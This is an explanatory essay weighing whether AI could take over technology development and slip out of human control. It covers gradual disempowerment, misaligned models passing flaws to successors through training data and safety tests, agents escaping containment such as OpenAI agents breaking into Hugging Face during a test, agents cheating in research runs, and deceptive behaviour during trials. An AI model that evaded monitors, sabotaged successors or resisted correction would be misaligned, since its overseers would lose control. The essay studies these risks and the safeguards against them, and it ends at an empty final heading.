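# Could AI take over most technology development and slip out of human control?

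## What it would mean for AI to take over technology development

The technology domain covers designing, building, running and securing software, computing infrastructure, chips and AI systems. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of this work. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them and carry out a growing share of the research. Some researchers expect AI to go on to manage whole projects, including the development of new AI, until people can no longer steer or stop the process. Others think AI systems will remain tools that their owners can direct and switch off, however much of the work they do.

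The mathematician Alan Turing argued in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon surpass people, who should at some stage expect the machines to take control. In a 1965 paper, the statistician I. J. Good described how machines could keep improving. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outperformed every person at every intellectual task could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a phrase that now covers any AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. He added the condition that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

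### One change to a piece of software

Suppose that the export button on a website stops working. The example comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the company that develops the Claude models. Getting a repair to the website's users takes roughly these steps:

1. Someone decides that the fault deserves attention ahead of other work and writes a short description of it.
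2. A developer reproduces the fault, reads the code and forms a theory of the cause.
3. The developer changes the code on a branch, a separate copy of the project where a mistake harms nobody.
4. A set of automatic tests runs on the changed copy, and the developer repairs whatever fails.
5. A colleague reads the change and approves it or sends it back.
6. The developer merges the branch into the main copy, which the whole team shares.
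7. A deployment pipeline, the chain of programs that turns code into a running service, installs the new version, often on a few servers before the rest. An engineer watches the error rate and restores the old version if it climbs.

Programs ran the tests and copied the files long before current AI systems arrived. People did the work that required reading, writing or judgement, and they held the passwords. An AI system can now diagnose a fault like this one and write a repair that passes the tests. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes before they can merge. A retrospective analysis found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's claude.ai service.

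The final step extends to the backend, the machines and services that run AI systems and other software. It includes power, chips, clusters, networks, access credentials, deployment pipelines and stored model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). Whoever controls the backend can install, alter or remove software, no matter who wrote it. Technology development also includes hardware. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these models designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing.

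### From suggesting code to building a successor

By Anthropic's own account, its staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code between 2023 and 2025 and copied the output into their text editors. A suggestion could reach the product only if a person pasted it in.

An AI agent removes that pause. It takes actions over many steps, such as running code, to reach a goal that someone gave it. The first coding agents wrote and edited files; current ones also run the code and can keep going for hours. Agents are usually measured by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running series of measurements from a research organisation that tests AI, defines this as the length of task at which an agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually half the time. Task length here means the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent spends. Epoch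 AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a test called MirrorCode, in which AI systems rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code. One attempt ran for 19 days with no human intervention.

A coordinator is an AI agent that splits a project into tasks, assigns them to other agents, checks the results and decides what to do next. By February 2026, Anthropic's publicly available coding tool had a setting that let a lead agent assign work to several other agents in parallel, as *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes. With this setting, the user talks mainly to the lead agent, and much of the project's communication is between agents.

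A system more advanced than the coordinator would design and develop its own successor with no human help, a process called recursive self-improvement. This does not exist yet, and Anthropic does not regard it as inevitable, though the company thinks it could come before most institutions are ready. AI research is already partly automated, in that AI systems do some of the research and engineering that improves AI systems. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is also supposed to work under human supervision. Whether such systems would speed up their own improvement without limit is a separate question.

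### How a coordinator runs a project

In one well-documented case, Anthropic assigned 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, to write out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). The job resembles a large software project because it involves a great deal of code, in parts that depend on one another and that each have to pass a test.

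The lead first plans, dividing the goal into tasks small enough to hand out. In this run Anthropic had already done some of this work. The agents received 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones), a one-sentence sketch of the classical proof, the necessary definitions and 47 smaller results from an earlier version of the project. They had no other guidance on how to prove the theorem or organise themselves.

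The lead then delegates. With a thousand workers, the difficulty is keeping track of the work, so the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log what they finished. Early attempts at the previous version had failed because agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The team's structure matters too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. A lead with helpers looks more like the first arrangement.

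The helpers tested and merged their work the same way as in the repair of the export button. Each worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, where it built its proofs with Lean's own tools. Each also had its own branch in Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code. When a piece was ready, the helper asked to merge it into the main branch, where a grading program checked it. The team finished in 28.7 hours, while the earlier version had taken a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days. No researcher steered the team, though software sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to keep going.

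The project produced a proof, so there was nothing to deploy. In a commercial project, the coordinator would also start the deployment pipeline, watch the error rate and order a return to the old version if something broke. Technically this takes only a few more commands, but the coordinator would need credentials for the backend, and its mistakes could reach the public before any person had looked at them. Mathematics is also easier to coordinate because Lean can check whether each piece is correct, while most software has no equally reliable check.

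### The phases of AI research

Producing a new AI model takes more than writing code. To find out how much of the work AI does, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho listed more than sixty tasks in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations, but in far too little detail for this purpose. The listed tasks fall into six phases, which Envisioning's glossary entry on the proposal, *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), names as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

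Suppose a team suspects that a model would learn more from a smaller, cleaner set of training texts. The team first decides to pursue this question over others and commits computing time to it. It then designs the experiment by settling what to compare with what, and builds it by writing the code and assembling the texts. Running the experiment is specialised work, which Epoch AI divides into watching training runs and fixing the ones that go wrong, keeping large hardware clusters working, and keeping the finished model available to its users. The team then analyses the results and communicates them to whoever chooses the next question.

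Epoch AI's researchers also rate each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, the AI assists, while a person mostly directs the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At 5, it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. Moving from 4 to 5 adds rather little to the amount of work the AI does, but it removes the person who approves the output. Denain, Kwon and Ho call the ratings quite subjective, and they concede that future AI might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would not capture.

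### A share of tasks and a share of decisions

AI's share of the tasks in a project doesn't determine how much control it has. If AI does 990 of 1,000 tasks and people do the other ten, including choosing the goal and approving the release, people still make the most important decisions. But an AI system that does only one of the tasks would make the project's most consequential choice if that task were deciding, on its own, whether to release.

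Published figures on how much of this work AI does count different things. Anthropic attributed more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026 to Claude. Four months later, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the lower figure in its title for a more demanding measure, the share of work that Claude leads. OpenAI says its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 divided the work similarly. People chose an open problem in AI safety and wrote the rubric for scoring answers, and Claude agents designed all the experiments.

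Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, propose dividing decisions between AI and people according to risk. AI would decide low-risk routine matters by itself, make proposals under human supervision at moderate risk, and only support human decisions at high risk. Liu and Xu add that a human choice counts only if it actually shapes the outcome. If an AI system selects the evidence and drafts three plans from it, a manager who picks one has formally made the decision. How much the manager decided in substance depends on whether they could have noticed that a fourth plan was missing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, therefore want companies to track the use of AI in high-stakes decisions separately, alongside tests of what AI can do and records of how researchers spend their time.

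### What control consists of

Writers on AI often discuss "loss of control" without defining control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway.

Whoever is in control needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening to reach their goals. An office thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with the 20°C that someone chose, and turns the heating on or off. The loop also needs enough capacity to cope with disturbances, its parts must work towards the same goal, and those in charge must be able to change that goal later. For an engineer using a coding agent, this means being able to see what the agent does, direct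 it, correct it and stop it. In the narrow sense, people have control over AI systems when they have these four abilities. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop the systems, whether or not the systems sought it.

Oversight is part of this. It means that people, or tools they control, check AI systems' work and behaviour. Chan and colleagues treat it as understanding the development process and exercising informed control over it, and they measure the gap between how much oversight a project needs and how much it gets. An engineer who can open every log but has time to read only one in a hundred provides little oversight.

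Chin and colleagues prefer a wider sense of control, in which people can lose control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without AI gaining anything. For example, courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence have lost some control even though the software has gained none. The related idea of gradual disempowerment is that people lose influence through many small handovers to AI, with no single act of seizure. Most accounts of loss of control place more emphasis on misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended.

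In either sense, control comes in degrees, and it matters who holds it and at what level. Chin and colleagues use the example of a delivery company that sets the routes while its drivers steer the trucks. The company doesn't need to control the steering as long as the parcels arrive. A software team that no longer chooses the wording of its own code may not need that control either, as long as the software works. But the team may also no longer understand the code well enough to notice when the software fails.

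### Four separate claims

The prospect of an AI takeover of technology development bundles together four claims:

1. AI does a large share of the work.
2. It does that work with little supervision.
3. People lose control of the AI systems that do it.
4. People cannot get that control back.

Evidence for one of these often appears in arguments for the next, and the inference can fail at each step.

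At Anthropic, AI does a large share of the work, but people are still heavily involved. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive AI agents there were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Yet 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for human input, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. These delays are evidence that people still respond to the agents, but not that they check the work, since a hurried employee can approve a change without reading it.

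AI agents can work with little supervision and still be under human control, as they were in the Fermat project. No researcher directed the 1,000 agents, but Martin reports that none of them had internet access, that a classifier examined every shell command and file edit before it ran, and that a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. All traffic in and out of the sandboxes, including each agent's calls to the Claude model, went through one gateway, so closing it would have stopped the whole team. Anthropic called the project a "toy experiment", and its task needed nothing from the outside world. An agent that maintains a live service needs outside access, so it cannot be isolated as tightly.

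People can lose control and later recover it. Chin and colleagues mention AI agents that inadvertently shut down systems at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, while working on its code. The people responsible temporarily could not provide the service they intended to, but Amazon remained in charge of its data centres. Chin and colleagues cite earlier work by Stix and others that sorts losses of control by severity and by persistence, which can vary independently. For example, a severe outage may last only an afternoon, while a mild dependence on AI systems could last for decades if the people who once knew how to do the work have retired and nobody has trained replacements.

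## The case that human control will slip

AI could do most of the work in technology development, much of it unsupervised, and still leave people in charge, so those who expect people to lose control need further premises. The fullest statement of their case is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors come from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, and its lead author, Alan Chan, also led the work on measuring automation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control gradually. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, by the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026), looks at what the leading companies intend, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* considers a future in which flaws compound as models build their successors.

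Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems are on track to do most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it.
2. People will play a shrinking part in this work, because there isn't enough human attention to follow what so many AI systems do.
3. As people step back, they lose the opportunities and the expertise they need to find and fix problems, and nobody yet knows how to use AI systems reliably for oversight instead.
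4. Without that correction, results drift away from what people want. This could happen because companies and governments no longer depend on people, or because misaligned AI systems pass their flaws to their successors.
5. People don't notice in time, or they notice and fail to act together.
6. Eventually they have no realistic way to regain control.

All six premises are at least partly empirical. A company can measure how much of its research AI carries out, how much of the output anyone reads, and whether its engineers can still explain the code. Researchers can use small models to test whether flaws build up from one generation to the next. They can't run a comparable experiment on whether a government would serve citizens whose labour it didn't need, so that claim rests on history and analogy. Whether people could regain control is also a question of fact, but answering it requires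 a value judgement about which forms of influence are meaningful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of meaningful influence and the permanent absence of realistic means to restore it.

Because the argument depends on every premise, its conclusion is less likely than any one of them. A reader who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give all of them together about 26%. Proponents improve these odds by offering two routes to the drift in premise 4, only one of which has to work.

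### Handing over work, understanding and decisions

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also do so without trying, because none of the systems can run without human labour and thought. Customers can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and customers can pay because they do useful work too. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century.

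If AI does the same work better or more cheaply, workers will no longer receive most of the income. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent citizens whose wages it no longer taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate the influence they get from being needed as workers and taxpayers because they have never seen a society without it.

The loss of human control could be mild or severe. In the mild form, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy while their share of economic influence shrinks, and growth figures may look excellent throughout. In the severe form, absolute disempowerment, AI-run activity outbids people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. Neither form requires a sudden jump in what AI can do or a plan by any AI system to take over.

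*Gradual Disempowerment* is about whole societies. In the same process inside a technology company, people would first hand over the work to AI and then rely on AI to understand it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". He also wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote him in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They expect the volume of AI output to threaten oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for an expert to understand.

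Decisions can also pass to AI without anyone formally delegating them. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a system that can only give advice becomes an actor as fast as its user stops second-guessing it. Suppose a manager checks an AI system's first twenty recommendations, finds them all sound, and approves the next two hundred unread. The system has gained no new permissions. A safety test before launch might have correctly shown that no single answer could do much harm, but it could not have measured the manager's later reliance, which developed in response to the answers.

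Piper argues that the leading AI companies are deliberately steering towards this arrangement. In Piper's account, people at OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually read experimental results and reports produced by AI systems and try to check that the systems are still on task. A research director would still be reading a report on the next generation of models when another arrived. Two years of work might take two weeks, at least according to an AI-written summary. As evidence, Piper cites OpenAI's 2028 target for an automated researcher and the company's report that the share of its research computing used for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months.

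The title of Piper's essay goes further than this evidence supports. The companies have announced a smaller role for people in research, but they have not announced that they will give up the power to stop it. Piper treats these as nearly the same because the director would depend on the AI systems to learn what those systems were doing. The director could still halt any project, but might have no good way of knowing which one to halt.

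### Whether owners and governments would let it happen

The main objection to the gradual route is that somebody would still own the AI. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, rough notes posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that some would still own companies, land and shares, and that AI systems could invest on their behalf. If AI systems somehow earned income of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50%. The leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies could also ask a truthful AI adviser whether they were about to lose control, and would have every reason to act on the answer.

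On this view, the gradual route ends either with misaligned AI systems whose advice and investments fail their owners, or with a small group of people holding most of the power. The second outcome could be terrible for everyone else, but humans would still be in control. The notes estimate that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. They add that handing decisions to a competent, aligned system might increase people's effective control, and that a slow process leaves time to respond.

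Defenders of the gradual route reply that people can formally own something without controlling it. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has no say in how the government spends it. An AI system that serves a ministry or corporation may likewise put the institution's interests above those of the person nominally in charge. People who live on dividends or state payments also depend on the state to protect their property, and they can't fall back on wages if it stops doing so. The royal example is imperfect, though, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which were obvious to everyone involved.

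Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing the loss of control may not be enough to prevent it. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on influencing policy and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect human jobs. The disagreement is then about whether competition would outweigh the self-interest of the people at the top.

Jedlička (2026) criticises this scenario on sociological grounds in *Why do we need social singularity?*. In Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, every feedback loop strengthens the trend, and society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects political movements, institutional resistance and open conflict, any of which could redirect or reverse the adoption of AI. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect AI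 to weaken it, because strikes lose their force when employers can use AI instead, and firms that keep people in charge may lose out to firms that don't. Jedlička's criticism gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but less reason to think that resistance would succeed.

### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

The other route depends on misalignment. Chan and colleagues argue that, without enough oversight, misaligned AI systems could "poison" the development of their successors. For example, a model that prepares training data for the next model could pass on its own misaligned behavior through the data, by accident or deliberately. If it also helped to design the safety tests, the tests might not detect that behavior. The new model would then prepare data for the one after it, and even fewer people would be able to see what had changed.

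Anthropic describes a loss of human control as one possibility in the third of its three scenarios for the future. The rare misalignment in today's models could become more frequent and less well understood with each generation, until people lose control. Models might instead discover safety methods that people have missed, or be wise enough to halt development if they found none. Anthropic is less certain about which outcome would follow than about almost anything else in the scenario, and it warns that people may be unable to build the tools they would need to see which one was developing.

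Some experimental evidence suggests that problems can accumulate. In self-distillation, a model learns from its own output without needing human supervision. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) found that safety could degrade over successive rounds even though the initial model did not appear unsafe. The paper offers only a first hypothesis about the cause, and leaves open whether the same thing happens when the training is meant to improve a model's abilities. Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour more broadly, but *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey of the risks of repeated updates, notes that this does not by itself show that behaviour drifts over a series of updates.

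Even a small risk per generation of models can add up. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each generation has an independent 2% chance of containing a serious flaw that its developers miss. The chance of at least one such flaw in *n* generations is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% after 10 generations and 64% after 50.

The independence assumption means that a flaw in one generation doesn't change the chance of a flaw in the next. Real models share data, methods and tests with their predecessors, so their flaws are likely to have common causes. This can lower the chance that a flaw ever occurs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's tests have a blind spot, which would give each generation a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and a 90% chance that the tests are sound and nothing gets through. Before anyone knows which is true, each generation still has a 2% risk. But the chance of at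 least one flaw is only 9% after 10 generations, and it never exceeds 10%. The danger is concentrated in the companies with the blind spot, which would probably release one flawed model after another. *Evolutionary Safety* identifies one way this could happen, in which an evaluator with a fixed bias repeatedly distorts which updates survive.

Inheritance can instead raise the total risk. If each generation made the next harder to check, so that the risk of a serious flaw rose by one percentage point each time, from 2% to 11%, the chance of at least one would be 49% after only 10 generations.

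Later detection could also lower the risk. If later checks found nine out of ten escaped flaws, and developers repaired them before they did damage or reached a successor, the remaining risk would be 0.2% per generation. The totals would fall to 2% after 10 generations and about 10% after 50. This only works if the later checks are good at finding what the earlier ones missed and developers can still act on the findings. Bodkin and colleagues point out that flaws in a trained model are costly to repair because developers have to train the model again. The calculation also doesn't estimate how many serious flaws would lead to a loss of control.

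A flaw is much more dangerous in a system that can resist correction. Chan and colleagues worry that misaligned systems could get around containment, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026 when they broke into the company Hugging Face during a security test. More capable systems might keep running outside their operators' infrastructure, in networks that are hard to contain. Developers could then be unable to remove a flaw even after finding it.

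### Whether AI could correct its own flaws

Repairs can compound just as flaws can. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* describes a loop in which AI systems are aligned well enough to do honest work on alignment, which makes their successors better aligned and better at that work. In the illustration, if the risk started at 2% and each generation halved it for the next, the total risk would stay below 4% however many generations followed.

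*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives this objection some support. AI systems searched for training methods that would reduce known alignment failures in other models, and found some that worked. Giving the systems a human-chosen research direction did not improve their best results. The systems sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 runs for this, though none of the confirmed attempts became a reported method.

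Those who fear inherited flaws can answer that this experiment involved failures people had already described and could measure. Each method trained for about 30 minutes on one GPU, a chip used for AI, and the researchers scored it against fixed benchmarks. The paper notes that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, which would make them slow and expensive to study. A badly misaligned system could also sabotage the research while appearing to help, as the Alignment Forum notes acknowledge. Both sides therefore expect some compounding. They disagree about whether the first systems to do this work will be aligned enough to start the process in the right direction, and whether people could tell if they weren't.

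### Who holds the view, and how strongly

Most of these writers say that people *could* lose control, but few say that they will. Chan's co-authors include OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Their paper calls the impacts uncertain. AI might surpass people in a few fields long before it does in most others, which would give society time to adapt, and it might also speed up safety research. Anthropic thinks its second scenario is more likely. In that scenario, AI does much of the development, but people still set research directions and judge the results.

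In a 2025 podcast interview published by Robert Wilbin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* who used to lead a team at Anthropic, said that humanity faces a high risk of gradual disempowerment even if every AI does exactly what it is told. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats this as the baseline outcome if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, and doubts that humans would survive it for long. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, calls fully autonomous self-improvement probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". The computer scientist John Thickstun is calmer in the same article and notes that developers have used older models to help build newer ones for years. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without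 human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the British prime minister warned that self-improving AI could remove humans from the loop.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to an interview for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 25 accepted. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviewers asked them what risks they saw in AI systems that automate AI research, and how worried they were about these "compared to other AI risks". They did not ask how likely people were to lose control, so the answers show levels of concern rather than probabilities.

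According to the abstract, 20 of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In the paper's chart, Bodkin and colleagues count only 14 who rated it a serious or primary risk. The two figures may reflect different ways of sorting the answers, but the paper doesn't explain the difference, so "a majority" is a safer summary than "80%". In 18 interviews, participants said that automated research would amplify other AI risks. In 17, they feared that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it, which is the concern closest to this section's argument. One professor predicted that once people became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

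Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. The academics were more sceptical than the researchers at AI companies. Company researchers attributed the difference to having seen the progress first-hand. Sceptics pointed out that believers are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies need to impress investors.

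Field and colleagues recruited ten of their 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and seven because they had published on automated research or intelligence explosions. The sample was not random, and the researchers do not claim to have found a consensus. One author identified the themes alone, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, when participants could still name an AI that writes 10,000 correct lines of code as a milestone to watch for.

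## The case that the systems will stay controllable

People can expect humans to stay in charge of AI even if it keeps improving. The fullest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades but remained tools. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), also by them, explains that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

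Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that a loss of control follows. In the 2025 essay, they argue that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They call this the median outcome but give no probability for it, and their analysis excludes military AI.

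### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" confuses the debate, because nobody can define it well or measure it on a single scale. They instead distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. In these terms, the fear is that growing capability will give AI systems more power, and that this power will lead to a loss of control. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving the systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit how much power capable systems get.

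A coding agent might be able to write the command that replaces a bank's payment software, but it can't carry the command out without a password for the bank's servers. The agent's power therefore depends largely on what the bank lets it do, and not only on the capability it gained in training.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a very capable system could get the password by outwitting or persuading whoever holds it, because the people it faces would have AI tools of their own. Machines win where speed is decisive, as in chess, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider such tasks rare. When a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts and people control the whole system. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They criticise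 one set of persuasion tests in which participants had nothing at stake or stood to lose something like a £20 bonus.

Even if they are right about persuasion, AI could gain authority without it. The manager who stopped reading an AI system's recommendations after twenty good ones had sensible reasons to trust it, and nobody had to persuade the manager to do so.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to hand over authority in stages. A system has to perform reliably where less is at stake long before it makes consequential decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A deceptive system could behave well during the trial and badly afterwards, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem. AI helps to detect deception as well as to produce it, and developers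 can examine a model's internals. They add that this advantage depends on the system's design and on how much developers invest in understanding it.

### Safety engineering for AI agents

Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of control focus too much on two extremes. One is alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI system while it runs. The other is human-in-the-loop control, which makes a person approve every action and so removes most of the benefit of automation. The person then approves actions without properly checking them, or the company loses out to a less careful rival. Older fields of engineering offer many methods between these extremes.

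Suppose a company assigns an agent to repair the broken export button. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets only the access the task requires, perhaps one branch of the code and a test database without customer records. A separate program installs the repair on 1% of the servers. That program has a circuit breaker, a rule that halts the installation if errors pass a threshold, and a fail-safe that returns the servers to the old version if the new one crashes. Monitoring software alerts an engineer to unusual activity, and auditors read a sample of the logs every month. No one approves each step, but even a badly misaligned agent could do little direct damage.

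These measures limit the agent's actions more than its output. If the repair contains a hidden security hole that causes no errors, the installation program will put it on every server. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend formal verification, which proves that code meets its specification, but this helps only if someone has specified the property that matters. They expect specification and oversight to make up a growing share of human work, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to monitoring and programming machines.

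Safety engineers have begun to apply their methods to loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses a technique from safety-critical industries that models people, organisations and machines together as a structure of controls. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay in the same tradition, describes loss of control as an unfolding process more than a single moment. This gives people many points at which to interrupt it, but it also means that an organisation has to keep its controls working for as long as it uses the system.

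Least privilege, which limits an agent to the access its job requires, protects less as the job gets broader. The agent that repairs the button needs one branch of the code, but a coordinator that plans a whole project may need the entire codebase, a computing budget and permission to start other agents. In a lecture at Gresham College, Jones (2026) contrasts specialised AI systems with general-purpose ones, which have no single standard of correctness to check their work against. People therefore have to contain general-purpose systems by filtering, monitoring and staying involved in decisions.

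### Owners, credentials and insiders

According to the engineering argument for control, a trained model does nothing until a computer runs it, and somebody owns that computer and pays for its electricity. To change anything elsewhere, the model needs a network connection and usually credentials, such as passwords or access keys. An administrator can restrict the credentials to one database, make them expire within an hour or cancel them. On this view, a company decides how long an agent works alone and can reduce that time from 19 days to 19 minutes.

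Governments can also use these levers. According to The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, "hollowed out" firms*, the United States forced Anthropic to cut off global access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two flagship models at the time. This is good evidence that authorities can cut off users' access to a leading model, but much weaker evidence that anyone could stop a model that resisted, or would stop one that its own developer depended on.

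Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, develops the permissions argument in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). Companies have always given some employees access to important systems, knowing that these insiders could make mistakes or that an attacker could compromise them. They manage the risk by giving everyone an identity, limiting privileges and logging activity. Nadella would treat AI models the same way, whether or not they are malicious, to separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

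Nadella's proposal doesn't depend on anyone understanding the models. The essay concedes that developers can't trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights, and it sets the problem of alignment aside. Models can test one another, but that may only mean that one opaque system is checking another. The controls therefore have to be outside the model. This follows a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to alter whatever limits its access. Nadella also wants tamper-proof records that people can read, and he doesn't want any model to be solely responsible for verifying its own work. He wants an authorised person to always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task.

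Nadella repeated the comparison in Sydney in November, and the adviser Mark Neely endorsed it in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (2026). Neely writes that a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights over the treasury account, because how capable someone is and how much authority to give them are different questions. But most companies that deploy AI answer both questions with a single click and keep no register of the authority they have delegated.

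AI models are harder to control than employees in some ways and easier in others. Wages, reputation and the threat of prosecution help keep employees honest, but none of these obviously works on a model. A company may also run a thousand copies of the same model, all with the same weakness. But it can record everything a model reads and writes, put it through thousands of simulated temptations before deploying it, and restore an earlier version if it behaves badly, none of which an employer can do with a person.

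Microsoft has also tried to specify how models themselves should behave. In September 2026 it released a 37-page draft of a Humanist AI Code of Conduct (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters it was a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

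Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code therefore states Microsoft's intentions and is not evidence of how any current model behaves. It also depends on alignment, since a rule about accepting shutdown only helps if training succeeds in instilling it. Nadella's external controls work without alignment, because a cancelled password blocks a model whatever it is disposed to do.

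### Whether owning the machines amounts to control

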